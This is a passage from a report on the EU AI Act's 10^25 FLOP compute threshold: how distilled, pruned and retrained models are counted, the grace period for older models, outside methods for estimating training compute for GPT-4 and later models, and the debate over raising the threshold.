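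In the third case, the student is the same size and trains on the same amount of text, but the teacher generates ten times as much, 5 × 10^13 tokens, and the developer discards nine tenths of it. Generating the text now takes 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which brings the student's total to 2.9 × 10^25. The student's legal total is now higher than the teacher's, even though the student might be small enough to run in a car.

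| Successor | What counts | Total in FLOP | Presumed to have systemic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same weights, trained further | Original training plus 3 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^25 | Yes |
| New student, all of the teacher's text kept | 1.2 × 10^24 plus 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.0 × 10^24 | No, if it is a separate model |
| New student, nine tenths of the text discarded | 1.2 × 10^24 plus 2.8 × 10^25 | 2.9 × 10^25 | Yes |

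With this teacher and student, the total crosses 10^25 once the teacher has generated about 1.6 × 10^13 tokens, or just over three for each one the developer keeps. That could happen before the developer starts training the student. The developer would have two weeks to notify the Commission, counted from when it knew the total would exceed the threshold.

The result for the third successor makes some sense, because careful selection gives better training data, and better data can make a small model considerably more capable. The compute spent on rejected text therefore contributes to the student's capability. But nobody could tell from the finished product whether the student is above the threshold, because the two students have the same number of parameters and were trained on the same number of tokens. A car maker would have to ask its supplier how much text the teacher generated, how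 much of it the developer kept, and whether any of it is public.

A small model's compute total also depends on where its weights came from. A developer can make a small model by cutting layers out of a large one and training what is left, a technique known as pruning. The guidelines don't mention pruning, but they count the compute used to train existing weights when a developer uses them as a starting point. On that basis, a pruned model with 2 × 10^10 parameters would start at the large model's 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and stay in the systemic-risk tier. Its provider might argue that only a fraction of the old compute should count because only a fraction of the old weights survive, but the guidelines don't provide for such a reduction.

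### Is a distilled model a separate model?

The second successor's low total helps its provider only if the student counts as a separate model, and the guidelines are in tension on that point. The annex on counting compute treats the teacher and student as distinct models and leaves out the teacher's training. Paragraph 23 lists distillation among the techniques a provider uses to develop "a" model, then treats all later development by the same provider as part of that model's lifecycle. If the student is a late stage in its teacher's lifecycle, the two are one model with a total of at least 2.1 × 10^25, and the student is in the tier regardless of how much compute its own training used.

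BioDiritto reads the guidelines in this second way and lists distillation, alongside fine-tuning, quantisation and merging, as development that generally doesn't produce a new model. DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a law firm's summary, reaches a similar result through different reasoning, stating that distilled and quantised versions of a model must take into account the FLOP used to create the original. The statement concerns the lower threshold, 10^23, but the same logic would put every distilled version of a GPT-4-class model above 10^25.

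DLA Piper's summary is right about quantised versions, because their weights are the original ones. It is wrong about distilled versions, since the annex lists the training of "parent model(s) used in distillation" among the compute that providers need not count. The summary is even harder to defend at the lower threshold. Only computation that directly updates the model's own parameters counts there, and training the teacher does not update the student's. The error makes little difference in this example, because the student's own 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP is already above the lower threshold of 10^23.

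In its April draft, the EU AI Office proposed to count the compute used to train any weights that a developer reused or combined, and anything "directly feeding into" the training of the new model. The draft did not exclude parent models, so a lawyer could have argued that a teacher model's training feeds into its student. However, the draft's own example was generating synthetic data, which involves running the teacher, not training it. The July text settled the point by adding an exclusion for parent models.

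BioDiritto's reading is harder to dismiss because it depends on what a model is rather than on which computation is counted. The annex seems to support it by excluding the parent's training "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model", so the Commission envisaged cases in which the parent and the student are the same model. The phrase is probably meant to prevent double counting. When a model learns from its own earlier outputs, the training that produced the earlier version is already in the total and shouldn't be added again. Read literally, the phrase would let a provider leave a model's original training out of the total by distilling the model into itself. That can't be the intention, since the annex also requires providers to count any computation that directly updated the model's parameters.

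A student trained from scratch is probably a separate model. The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to start with a large pre-training run, defined as the foundational run on a large amount of data that builds the model's general capabilities. Training from scratch on 10^13 tokens fits that definition. The April draft explicitly treated a model as distinct if the same developer had conducted another large pre-training run for it. The final text dropped that sentence but kept the run as the starting point. The broad reading, under which learning from a model's output is enough to join its lifecycle, would also go too far. If a developer always trained its next model partly on text from the last one, all of them would count as a single model.

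On the other hand, developers often market a distilled model as the small version of a well-known large one, and customers use it as a substitute. If the Commission read "model" broadly to stop providers from multiplying models by technical means, it would have had this kind of case in mind. A provider that wants to be safe can include the distilled model in the risk assessment it already carries out for the large one. A provider that treats the distilled model as separate still owes the ordinary duties for general-purpose models, and the Commission could designate that model as having systemic risk if it proved nearly as capable as the large one.

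### The grace period for older models

What counts as one model also determines how long a provider has to comply. Article 111(3) gives providers until 2 August 2027 for models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025. The European Commission adds that this covers such models "throughout their entire lifecycle", which includes all later development by the same provider. The provider therefore also has until August 2027 for a version released in October 2026, if that version comes from the same pre-training run as a model that was on the EU market before 2 August 2025.

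Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* makes this connection and calls the Commission's comment "very welcome" for the industry. The grace period covers the original provider's continued work on its models. DLA Piper notes that another company that changes an older model enough to become the provider of a new one must comply immediately.

Whether a model gets a grace period depends on when it was released in the EU, not when it was trained. If two developers both finished pre-training in early 2025, but one released its model in July and the other in September, the first has until August 2027 to comply and the second got no grace period. The Commission expected providers to notify it within two weeks of 2 August 2025 if, on that date, they were still training a systemic-risk model or had trained one but not released it.

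Even in August 2027, providers of older models will not have to retrain them or make them unlearn material where that isn't possible. They may leave gaps in the account of a model's training data if the information no longer exists or would be disproportionately hard to recover, but they have to disclose and justify those gaps in their copyright policy and in the public summary of the training content.

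OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo in 2023, GPT-4o in 2024 and GPT-4.1 in April 2025. All three were on the market before the cut-off of 2 August 2025, so each has the grace period in its own right, whether or not it shares a pre-training run with another model. GPT-5 followed on 7 August 2025, five days after the cut-off. OpenAI can claim the extra two years for GPT-5 if it built the model on the pre-training run behind an earlier release. If GPT-5 had a new run of its own, the duties applied from the day it was released. The version number doesn't establish which run was used, and OpenAI does not appear to have published that information.

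A court would probably be less generous than the Commission. Article 111(3) plainly protects companies that had released a model before the rules applied and could not start over, but that reasoning is harder to extend to a version a company designed in 2026, when it already knew the rules. The Commission's reading also sets no limit on later training. A provider could use more compute for it than for the original run and keep the grace period, as long as it didn't begin a new large pre-training run. Under the April draft, adding more than 3 × 10^24 FLOP to a systemic-risk model would have created a distinct model, which would presumably have lost the grace period. But only the Commission enforces these rules, and it would be awkward for it to fine a provider for relying on its published guidelines.

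Enforcement began in August 2026, and Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) advises providers to confirm which of their models are currently subject to the requirements and to document the basis for that analysis. For a later release, the useful evidence would be a record of its pre-training run and of the first EU release from that run.

The provider of a distilled model can't claim both a low compute total and the grace period. Suppose the student with a total of 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP came out in 2026 and its teacher in 2024. If the two count as one model, the student is in the systemic-risk tier, but its provider has until August 2027 to comply. If they count as separate models, the student is outside the tier, but the ordinary duties have applied since its release. For a model in a car that may be on the road for fifteen years, the low total matters far more than a delay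 with eight months left.

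## How can training compute be worked out when the developer does not publish it?

The provider can work out a model's training compute from its own records, and the AI Office learns the figure from the provider's confidential notification. Everyone else, including a company that builds the model into a phone or a toy, usually has to rely on outside estimates. These put GPT-4 above the 10^25 FLOP threshold with reasonable confidence, but they are too rough to show whether a model near the threshold is above or below it.

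### What developers disclose

OpenAI withheld the training compute figure for GPT-4. Its technical report, as quoted on the reference page *GPT-4*, contains "no further details about the architecture (including model size), hardware, training compute", and OpenAI cited competition and safety as the reasons. Companies that build on a model can get part of the answer from its provider, because Annex XII of the Act requires the provider to document the model's architecture and number of parameters for them. The annex does not mention training compute.

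Some developers do publish a total. *Apertus* (2025) estimates that the largest version of an open model trained on a Swiss supercomputer took 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP. *EngGPT2* (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) sets out the whole calculation for a much smaller model from the Italian company Engineering Group, in order to classify it under the AI Act. An outsider's methods can be checked against these two models.

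### Counting chips and hours

The Commission lets providers use any method they like, and the annex to its guidelines describes two. The first starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Training compute can be calculated as C = N × L × H × U, where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips, L is the time they ran in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U is the utilisation, the share of that peak the chips achieve on average. Utilisation is always well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from one another. For example, ten chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, running for 1,000 seconds at 40% utilisation, perform 4 × 10^18 FLOP.

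When the number of chips changes during training, the provider applies the formula to each period and adds up the results. Ciarfaglia and colleagues did this by training phase for Nvidia's A100 chip, which has a peak speed of 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP per second:

| Phase | Chip-hours | Utilisation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 235,000 | 21% | 5.5 × 10^22 |
| Training on long documents | 2,000 | 14% | 3.1 × 10^20 |
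| Mid-training on selected data | 12,000 | 8% | 1.1 × 10^21 |
| Fine-tuning and other post-training | 4,000 | about 8% | 3.6 × 10^20 |

The total is 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP. An outsider who knew the chip-hours would still have had to guess the utilisation. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the research group's guide to filling gaps in its database of models, gives 30% to 50% as typical for large training runs. Assuming 40% here gives 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, about twice the developers' figure and enough to move the estimate above the Commission's 10^23 criterion for a general-purpose model.

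Using the wrong peak speed can also distort the estimate. The Commission counts operations equally at any precision, but chips work faster at lower precision. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second for Nvidia's H800 chip with 16-bit numbers and 1.513 × 10^15 with 8-bit numbers. Assuming 8-bit numbers for a run that used 16-bit would therefore raise the estimate by about half. The utilisation figure may also include calculations that the Commission does not require developers to count, because developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and calculating them again later.

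The difficulty in estimating Apertus's training compute is choosing which training time to use. The main run used about 6 million chip-hours, excluding failures, downtime and some other overheads. With overheads included, the developers think a realistic figure is 90 days on 4,096 chips, or 8.8 million chip-hours. If these chips have the same peak speed as Nvidia's H100, the developers' published compute total implies a utilisation of about 32% over the 6 million hours. Applying 32% to the full 90 days would give almost exactly 10^25 FLOP, but the published total is a third lower.

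### Counting parameters and training text

The second method starts from the model and its training data:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data, counting every pass if the developer uses the same text more than once. In one of the European Commission's examples, a model trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, so D is about 10^13.

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. In the forward pass, which produces the model's output, the computer multiplies an incoming value by the parameter and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations. In the backward pass, the computer works out how to correct the model. It uses one multiplication and one addition to find how the error depends on the parameter, and another of each to carry the error back to the previous layer, which brings the total to six.

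The formula leaves out most of the computation that relates each token to the others in the text, which grows with the length of text the model handles at once. The Commission therefore recommends the formula only for "large" models, but its definition of large seems to be a mistake. Under that definition, the number of parameters must be well above one twelfth of the number of tokens in the input. Even for an input of a million tokens, one twelfth is only about 83,000, so every modern language model qualifies. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), whom the Commission cites for the formula, instead compare the input length with the model's width, which is the number of values that represent each token inside the model. The width is typically in the thousands, so the formula can noticeably undercount the compute for a model trained on long documents.

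For Apertus, which has 7 × 10^10 parameters and trained on 1.5 × 10^13 tokens, the formula gives 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, 7% below the published figure.

For many recent models, P has to be the number of active parameters, because only some of the parameters are used for each token. In these "mixture of experts" models, parts of the network come in several alternative versions, called experts, and the model sends each token to a few of them. The other experts do no arithmetic for that token. EngGPT2 has 1.6 × 10^10 parameters but uses about 3 × 10^9 at a time, and it was trained on 2.5 × 10^12 tokens. The active count gives 4.5 × 10^22 FLOP, about a fifth below the hardware estimate. The full count gives 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, more than four times the hardware estimate.

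The Commission's short formula uses the total number of parameters because it is meant for "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. For a mixture of experts, the provider can use the annex's more general rule, which multiplies the number of passes by the number of operations in each pass.

### GPT-4 worked both ways

Nobody outside OpenAI can check the inputs for GPT-4, but widely used figures exist for both methods. The hardware method takes 25,000 A100 chips running for 95 days at 34% utilisation:

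25,000 × (95 × 86,400) × (3.12 × 10^14) × 0.34 ≈ 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

The architecture method takes 2.8 × 10^11 active parameters and 1.3 × 10^13 tokens:

6 × (2.8 × 10^11) × (1.3 × 10^13) ≈ 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

The chip's peak speed is the only hardware input that is public. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) uses Epoch AI's data to estimate GPT-4's training run at 57 million chip-hours, equivalent to 25,000 chips running for 95 days. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) puts the duration at 90 to 100 days. Lee works at Epoch AI, which describes its basis for GPT-4 as secondhand reporting, so the two estimates do not independently confirm each other. The 34% figure is an assumption towards the low end of the typical range.

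The architecture figures come from Patel and Wong (2023), *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, a paywalled article in the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis. They wrote that their information came "from many sources". The details soon leaked, and The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) summarised them: about 1.8 trillion parameters, with 16 experts of about 111 billion each, two active at a time, and about 13 trillion training tokens. The leaked details also include about 55 billion shared parameters that every token uses. Together with two experts, that makes about 280 billion parameters per token.

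The close agreement between the two results shows that the figures are consistent, but it is weaker evidence of their accuracy than it seems. Patel and Wong covered the training hardware as well as the architecture, so both calculations may rest on the same sources. Anyone who knew one set of figures could also have worked out the other, so carefully invented figures would agree too.

A better reason for confidence is that the inputs could be quite wrong without changing the legal result. With the other hardware inputs unchanged, GPT-4 would fall below 10^25 FLOP only if training had lasted less than 44 days or utilisation had been under 16%. An earlier rumour, which The Decoder traces to the programmer George Hotz, was that GPT-4 had eight experts of 220 billion parameters each instead of sixteen smaller ones. If two of those were active at a time, training compute would be at least 3.4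 × 10^25 FLOP. According to the leak, GPT-4 was also trained on about 2 trillion more tokens to handle images. If all the active parameters took part in that training, it would add 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

### When even those figures are missing

For many models, no chip count or token count has leaked, so Epoch AI often estimates training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose compute is known. It then finds the compute that corresponds to the model's score on each curve and takes the median of these estimates.

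Epoch AI tested this by hiding the compute of models for which it had a figure and estimating it from their scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. Qwen-2.5 72B, which took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, was estimated at 1.5 × 10^25, and a model from Meta's Llama 3 family that took 6.3 × 10^24 was estimated at 2.0 × 10^25. Both models were below the EU threshold, but the method put them above it. Errors in this direction are likely to be more common for newer models, because developers keep getting better scores from the same compute.

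Prices and speeds give clues to a model's size, since larger models are slower and more expensive to run. According to Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second for $10 per million output tokens, while GPT-4 Turbo managed at most about 55 tokens per second and cost $30. Erdil compared these figures with the estimated cost of running GPT-4 on newer chips and concluded that GPT-4o had about 2 × 10^11 parameters, roughly an eighth of GPT-4's total, but warned that this could easily be off by a factor of two. Prices also include an unknown profit margin, which makes it harder to infer size from them.

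However, a model's size alone is a poor guide to its training compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, almost twice its estimate for GPT-4. If GPT-4o had 2 × 10^11 parameters and used all of them for every token, it would have needed about 3.2 × 10^13 training tokens to reach it, two and a half times as many as GPT-4 reportedly had. A product company therefore can't assume that a small, cheap model is below the threshold.

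Training compute can also be estimated from cost. Dividing the cost of a training run by the price of a chip-hour gives the number of chip-hours, which the hardware formula converts to FLOP. The Decoder reports a cost of about $63 million for GPT-4. At $1.10 per chip-hour, that covers the 57 million hours used above. At $2, it covers 31.5 million, and the estimate falls to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Company statements are often vaguer. Anthropic indicated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, from which Epoch AI derived a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP.

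### From GPT-4o to GPT-5

Epoch AI's published estimates for OpenAI's models after GPT-4 rest on different kinds of evidence, and most date from 2025:

| Model | Estimate in FLOP | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Reported chips and training time |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores |
| GPT-4o mini | 10^24 to 10^25 | A range used for estimating costs |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores |
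| GPT-4.1 | Above 10^25, no figure | Performance and OpenAI's available hardware |
| GPT-5 | Less than GPT-4.5, no figure | OpenAI's training strategy |

In a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated GPT-4o's training compute at 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP, with a one in ten chance that the true figure is lower. Even this well-known model may therefore fall below the threshold.

The GPT-4.5 figure is probably too low. For the spending analysis, Epoch AI used satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona and a third-party estimate to judge that OpenAI had trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At 35% utilisation, even the lowest of these numbers give 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, and the highest give 4.9 × 10^26. Epoch AI considers its evidence about the cluster and the duration better than its evidence about total compute. Other clues suggest a very large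 run. According to the notes in *GPT-4.5*, OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said no single cluster had enough compute for the model, and OpenAI charged ten times as much for its output as for GPT-4o's.

GPT-5 broke a pattern in which each whole-numbered GPT had used about a hundred times the compute of the one before. The news site Transformer calculates that continuing the pattern would have taken 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely took less compute than GPT-4.5. Developers used to spend about a hundred times as much compute on pre-training as on the stages after it. Around September 2024, they learned to train models to reason through problems at length, and more of this training improved the models at least as much as more pre-training did. Epoch AI estimates that the new techniques can cut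 the pre-training compute needed for a given performance by a factor of ten, though it stresses that this number is rough.

OpenAI could have applied the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the compute for experiments and perhaps the data, and that competition from Anthropic pushed it to get as much as possible out of a smaller model. The argument is plausible and fits what is known about GPT-4.5, but it relies on inferences about OpenAI's strategy, not on a measurement of either model.

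It also compares only the final training runs. Epoch AI asks whether a larger model's training should count towards a smaller model's total if the larger one wrote training text for it. The Commission does not count that training, but it does count the compute used to generate the text if the text isn't public. GPT-5's legal total could therefore be well above an outside estimate of its training run. GPT-5 is probably above 10^25 FLOP in any case, since Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's earlier GPT-4.1 and o3 are.

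### Why reinforcement learning is hard to see

Much of the new training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, such as a programming problem, many times. A program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Outsiders cannot estimate the compute used for this well with either formula.

Suppose a developer generates four attempts at each problem and trains on one. Generating a token takes two operations per parameter and training on one takes six, so the developer performs 4 × 2 + 6 = 14 operations per parameter for every token the model trains on. Applying the usual formula to the number of training tokens would count only the six training operations and miss more than half of the total. The discarded attempts should count in law, just as discarded synthetic data does.

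Chip-hours are a poor guide to training compute because utilisation is low and varies widely. Ciarfaglia and colleagues explain that generating text, synchronising the chips and working in small batches kept utilisation well below 10% in the last stage of their training. Denain and Wu assume 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning in the body of their article and 1% to 10% in its appendix. Across both ranges, compute estimates based on the same chip-hours could differ by a factor of twenty.

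For OpenAI's first reasoning models, the o-series, Epoch AI assumed that reinforcement learning added between 1% and 30% to the compute of the underlying model. If a base model took 8 × 10^24 FLOP, adding 1% brings the total to 8.1 × 10^24, while adding 30% brings it to 1.04 × 10^25, which is enough to put the model in the systemic-risk tier. The share has probably grown since. In 2025, Epoch AI cited an estimate that developers could scale up reinforcement learning tenfold every four months, though Epoch AI didn't expect that pace to last much more than a year.

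Epoch AI also doesn't use benchmark scores to estimate the training compute of reasoning models, because these models score better partly by spending more computation on each answer.

### Models released in 2026

Outsiders know less about the newest models than about GPT-4. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, an xAI model from 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It also estimated that training compute for leading language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that trend has held, some 2026 models have probably used more compute than Grok 4, though outsiders can't show it. The forum post *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* suggests that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 4.5, both from late 2025, used 10 to 25 times GPT-4's compute, but this is one analyst's guess.

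Public information about computing is now much better for companies than for individual models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of how much computing capacity five leading developers use for research, training and running their models. The estimates cover both rented and owned chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026.

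Such totals don't show how much compute went into a particular model. Denain and Wu of Epoch AI used company filings and Epoch's earlier estimates to find that final training runs accounted for only 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 22.6% at its rival MiniMax. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and similar work, only some of which counts towards a model's total under the Act.

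The threshold is also tiny compared with the compute these companies have. At 35% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, 10^25 FLOP on H100 chips costs about $16 million, which Anthropic was spending every three and a half hours. Lee calculated in December 2025 that a single Microsoft data centre in Atlanta could complete 23 training runs the size of GPT-4's in a month. In 2023, knowing that a developer had enough chips to cross the threshold was useful evidence about its models. A large developer can now cross it in an afternoon, so knowing what hardware it has no longer helps much in estimating the training compute of any one model.

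Estimates of training compute matter most for the smaller models that are likely to end up in consumer products. Epoch AI thinks o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini are probably below the 10^25 FLOP threshold, judging by their size, and the top of its range for GPT-4o mini is at the threshold. It also lists 22 models that it believes are below the threshold but cannot confidently rule out.

### How much error the Commission allows

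The European Commission lets providers estimate their training compute, partly because they often have to report it before training ends. The estimate must be, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. Providers must document their method, their assumptions and the remaining uncertainty.

A provider that reports 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP is saying that the true figure is between about 1.5 × 10^25 and 2.7 × 10^25, a range entirely above the threshold. If a provider reports 1.1 × 10^25, the true figure could be anywhere from 7.7 × 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^25, but the provider still has to notify. A provider whose honest estimate is 9.5 × 10^24 does not have to notify, even though the true figure might be 1.2 × 10^25.

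This gives a provider near the threshold a reason to choose the lowest assumptions it can defend. The documentation makes that riskier, since the AI Office can compare the assumptions with the provider's records. The margin also does not raise the threshold to 1.3 × 10^25. Article 51 refers to the compute actually used, so a provider that later finds it has passed 10^25 can't rely on its old estimate.

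Outside estimates are much less precise. Epoch AI gives its database entries one of three confidence ratings, each with a 90% range. The table compares these with the Commission's margin and shows how far an estimate has to be from 10^25 before its whole range falls on one side:

| Possible error | Whole range below 10^25 if the estimate is under | Whole range above 10^25 if the estimate is over |
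|---|---|---|
| 30%, the Commission's margin | 7.7 × 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^25 |
| Factor of 3, "confident" | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^25 |
| Factor of 10, "likely" | 10^24 | 10^26 |
| Factor of 31, "speculative" | 3.2 × 10^23 | 3.1 × 10^26 |

Apertus would stay below the 10^25 threshold even if its developers' estimate were 30% too low. GPT-4's estimate is above the threshold, but the margin of error for any of Epoch AI's ratings is wide enough that the true figure could be below it. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate. If that rating is taken literally and errors are spread evenly in both directions on a logarithmic scale, there would be more than a one in three chance that GPT-4 was below the threshold.

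A factor of 31 is surely too pessimistic, since it would allow for GPT-4 having been trained in only three days on the reported chips. The rating is a broad category for any estimate built mainly on unreported inputs. Epoch AI includes GPT-4 in its list of models above 10^25 and labels the estimate "low-precision", which is milder than the "speculative" it gives some others on the list. The reports would have to overstate GPT-4's compute by more than a factor of two to change its classification. This is possible, but there is no particular evidence for it.

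### What an outside estimate can settle

An outside estimate is more reliable for showing that a model is in the systemic-risk tier than for ruling it out, because most of what outsiders overlook, such as private synthetic data, discarded attempts and later fine-tuning, adds to the legal total. If a careful estimate based on chips or tokens already puts a supplier's model at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, counting the missing items would strengthen the conclusion. If the estimate is 6 × 10^24, the missing items could take the model over the threshold, and the Commission could designate it even below the threshold. Estimates from benchmark scores are weaker evidence either way, because they tend to be too high for efficient new models.

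An outside estimate does not change a model's legal position, because the presumption depends on the compute the provider actually used. Only the provider has records of how much text it generated and discarded, how long its reinforcement learning ran and whether it reused old weights. The Commission can demand those records, reject the provider's calculation, or accept that a model above 10^25 FLOP poses no systemic risk. A product company with good evidence that its supplier used 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model would still not know whether the supplier had received an exemption.

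A company that builds a supplier's model into its product can find out whether the model is classed as having systemic risk without learning the compute figure, which the supplier may want to keep secret. It can ask whether the supplier has notified the Commission about the model and whether the Commission has since exempted or designated it. It can also require the supplier by contract to report any change.

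## Is 10^25 operations still a sensible threshold?

When EU legislators chose 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2023, only GPT-4 and a handful of other models had passed it. The threshold no longer singles out the most advanced models, which is its purpose in Article 51. It still works as a simple first filter, and raising it tenfold, as some in the industry have asked, would probably exempt models considerably more capable than GPT-4. The Commission can change the figure without new legislation but does not appear to have done so as of early December 2026.

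### How many models are above it

The best public count of models over the threshold is Epoch AI's list of 33. Ten have compute estimates no higher than GPT-4's, and only two, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and xAI's Grok-3, have estimates above 10^26. Eight have no estimate, and for these Epoch AI inferred from their performance and their developers' hardware that they must exceed the threshold.

This count did not jump in spring 2026, despite second-hand reports that it had. The newest models on Epoch AI's list date from mid-2025, and the list still had 33 entries in late November 2026. In April 2026, Tech Jacks Solutions' *12 AI Models Now Exceed the EU AI Act's Systemic Risk Threshold* credited Epoch AI with a count of 12. In May, the same site's *Epoch AI May 7 Data* gave more than 30 and said the number had more than doubled. The 12 may be a count of developers, since the 33 models come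 from 12 of them. The May article also puts the growth of AI compute at 44-fold a year, roughly ten times Epoch AI's own figure for training runs.

The number of models in the legal tier could be higher or lower than 33. Epoch AI's list includes models regardless of whether their developers offer them in the EU, and it counts Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training when Epoch AI estimated its compute. The list also leaves out all models released since mid-2025, so the worldwide total is now almost certainly higher.

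Forecasts point steeply upwards. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, expected between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) covers the next line up, 10^26, in three scenarios:

| Scenario | Models above 10^26 by 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Investment stalls | About 10 | 61 |
| Trends continue | About 30 | 235 |
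| Investment booms and spreads | About 80 | 528 |

Epoch AI produced these numbers by first projecting the size of the largest training run from investment, chip prices and the length of runs. It then sampled the sizes of other models, assuming they would be spread below the largest run much as they had been since 2010. In the middle scenario, the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, a threshold set at the size of the largest run would be about a hundredth of the size of the largest run three years later, and nearly every serious developer would have crossed it.

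These forecasts cover only "notable" models, such as highly cited or record-setting ones, and count a base model and its later variants as one model. They are also hard to check because developers now disclose so little. Nobody outside the companies can say whether about 30 models will have passed 10^26 operations by January 2027.

### The argument for raising the line

*EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would exclude both of the models that Mistral, based in Paris, has on Epoch AI's list, at 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. No German developer is on the list, so Germany is presumably concerned about companies that might cross the current threshold later.

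Bertuzzi also reports that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported revising the threshold and adding a rebuttal mechanism. They did not necessarily want lighter rules. Providers can already contest the presumption under Article 52, so the experts may have wanted a clearer procedure than the Act offers.

*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission from mid-2025 in the German parliament's lobby register, asked the Commission to raise the threshold to 10^26 operations before the model rules started that August. It called the existing threshold too blunt because it catches less capable models than the legislators intended. The change would exempt 23 of the 25 models for which Epoch AI gives a compute figure, including GPT-4 and GPT-4o, although the hardware evidence suggests that GPT-4.5 would still be covered.

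Renting the chips to train a model with 10^25 FLOP now costs around $16 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. But testing the model for dangerous abilities, securing it and reporting incidents take specialist staff, and those costs don't shrink in proportion to the company. Carey adds that the Act sorts models into only two groups, with or without systemic risk, and so gives up the proportionality that risk-based regulation is supposed to provide. A model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP falls under the same article as one trained with forty times as much compute.

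A crowded tier is also a problem for the AI Office. If it has to supervise 200 models, it will have less time for the ten that could do the most damage.

### The argument for leaving it alone

A model doesn't become safer because a rival releases a better one. If a GPT-4-class model can write convincing fraudulent messages in every EU language, it can still do so in 2026, possibly from many more devices. This is a reasonable policy argument, but it fits the Act less well, because the Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and people no longer need such a model to commit this kind of fraud.

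Efficiency gives a better reason for caution about raising the threshold. Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same computation, so models trained with 10^25 FLOP become more capable over time. If, for illustration, the compute needed for a given level of performance fell to a third of its previous level each year, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2026 would match one trained with 27 times as much in 2023, or 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would exempt models far stronger than any that existed when legislators chose the figure.

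Predictability also matters, because a developer planning a large training run needs to know which duties will follow. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, describes the issue as an early test of how the Act's adaptability fits with legal predictability. A fixed threshold is easier to plan around than one that might change during a run, even if everyone considers the number slightly wrong. Keeping the current threshold also does less harm than it appears to if the Commission is willing to exempt models that have clearly fallen behind.

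There is a fair case for some increase in the threshold, because a tier meant for the most advanced models shouldn't include hundreds of them. The case for a tenfold increase is weaker, because it is based on how much cheaper compute has become, without accounting for how much more each operation now achieves.

### What compute misses

The industry submission concedes that a compute threshold can overlook "substantial performance gains" achieved with relatively little compute. In Epoch AI's test of its own estimates, for example, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 took 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP to train but had the benchmark scores of a typical model trained with 4.6 × 10^24. Part of that gap may be noise, because estimates from benchmark scores are rough. If the gap is real, an equally efficient model trained with about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP would perform like a typical model at the threshold, while using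 far less compute than the amount that triggers the presumption.

Distillation widens the gap between training compute and capability, because a student model can learn much of what its teacher can do without the teacher's training compute counting towards the student's total.

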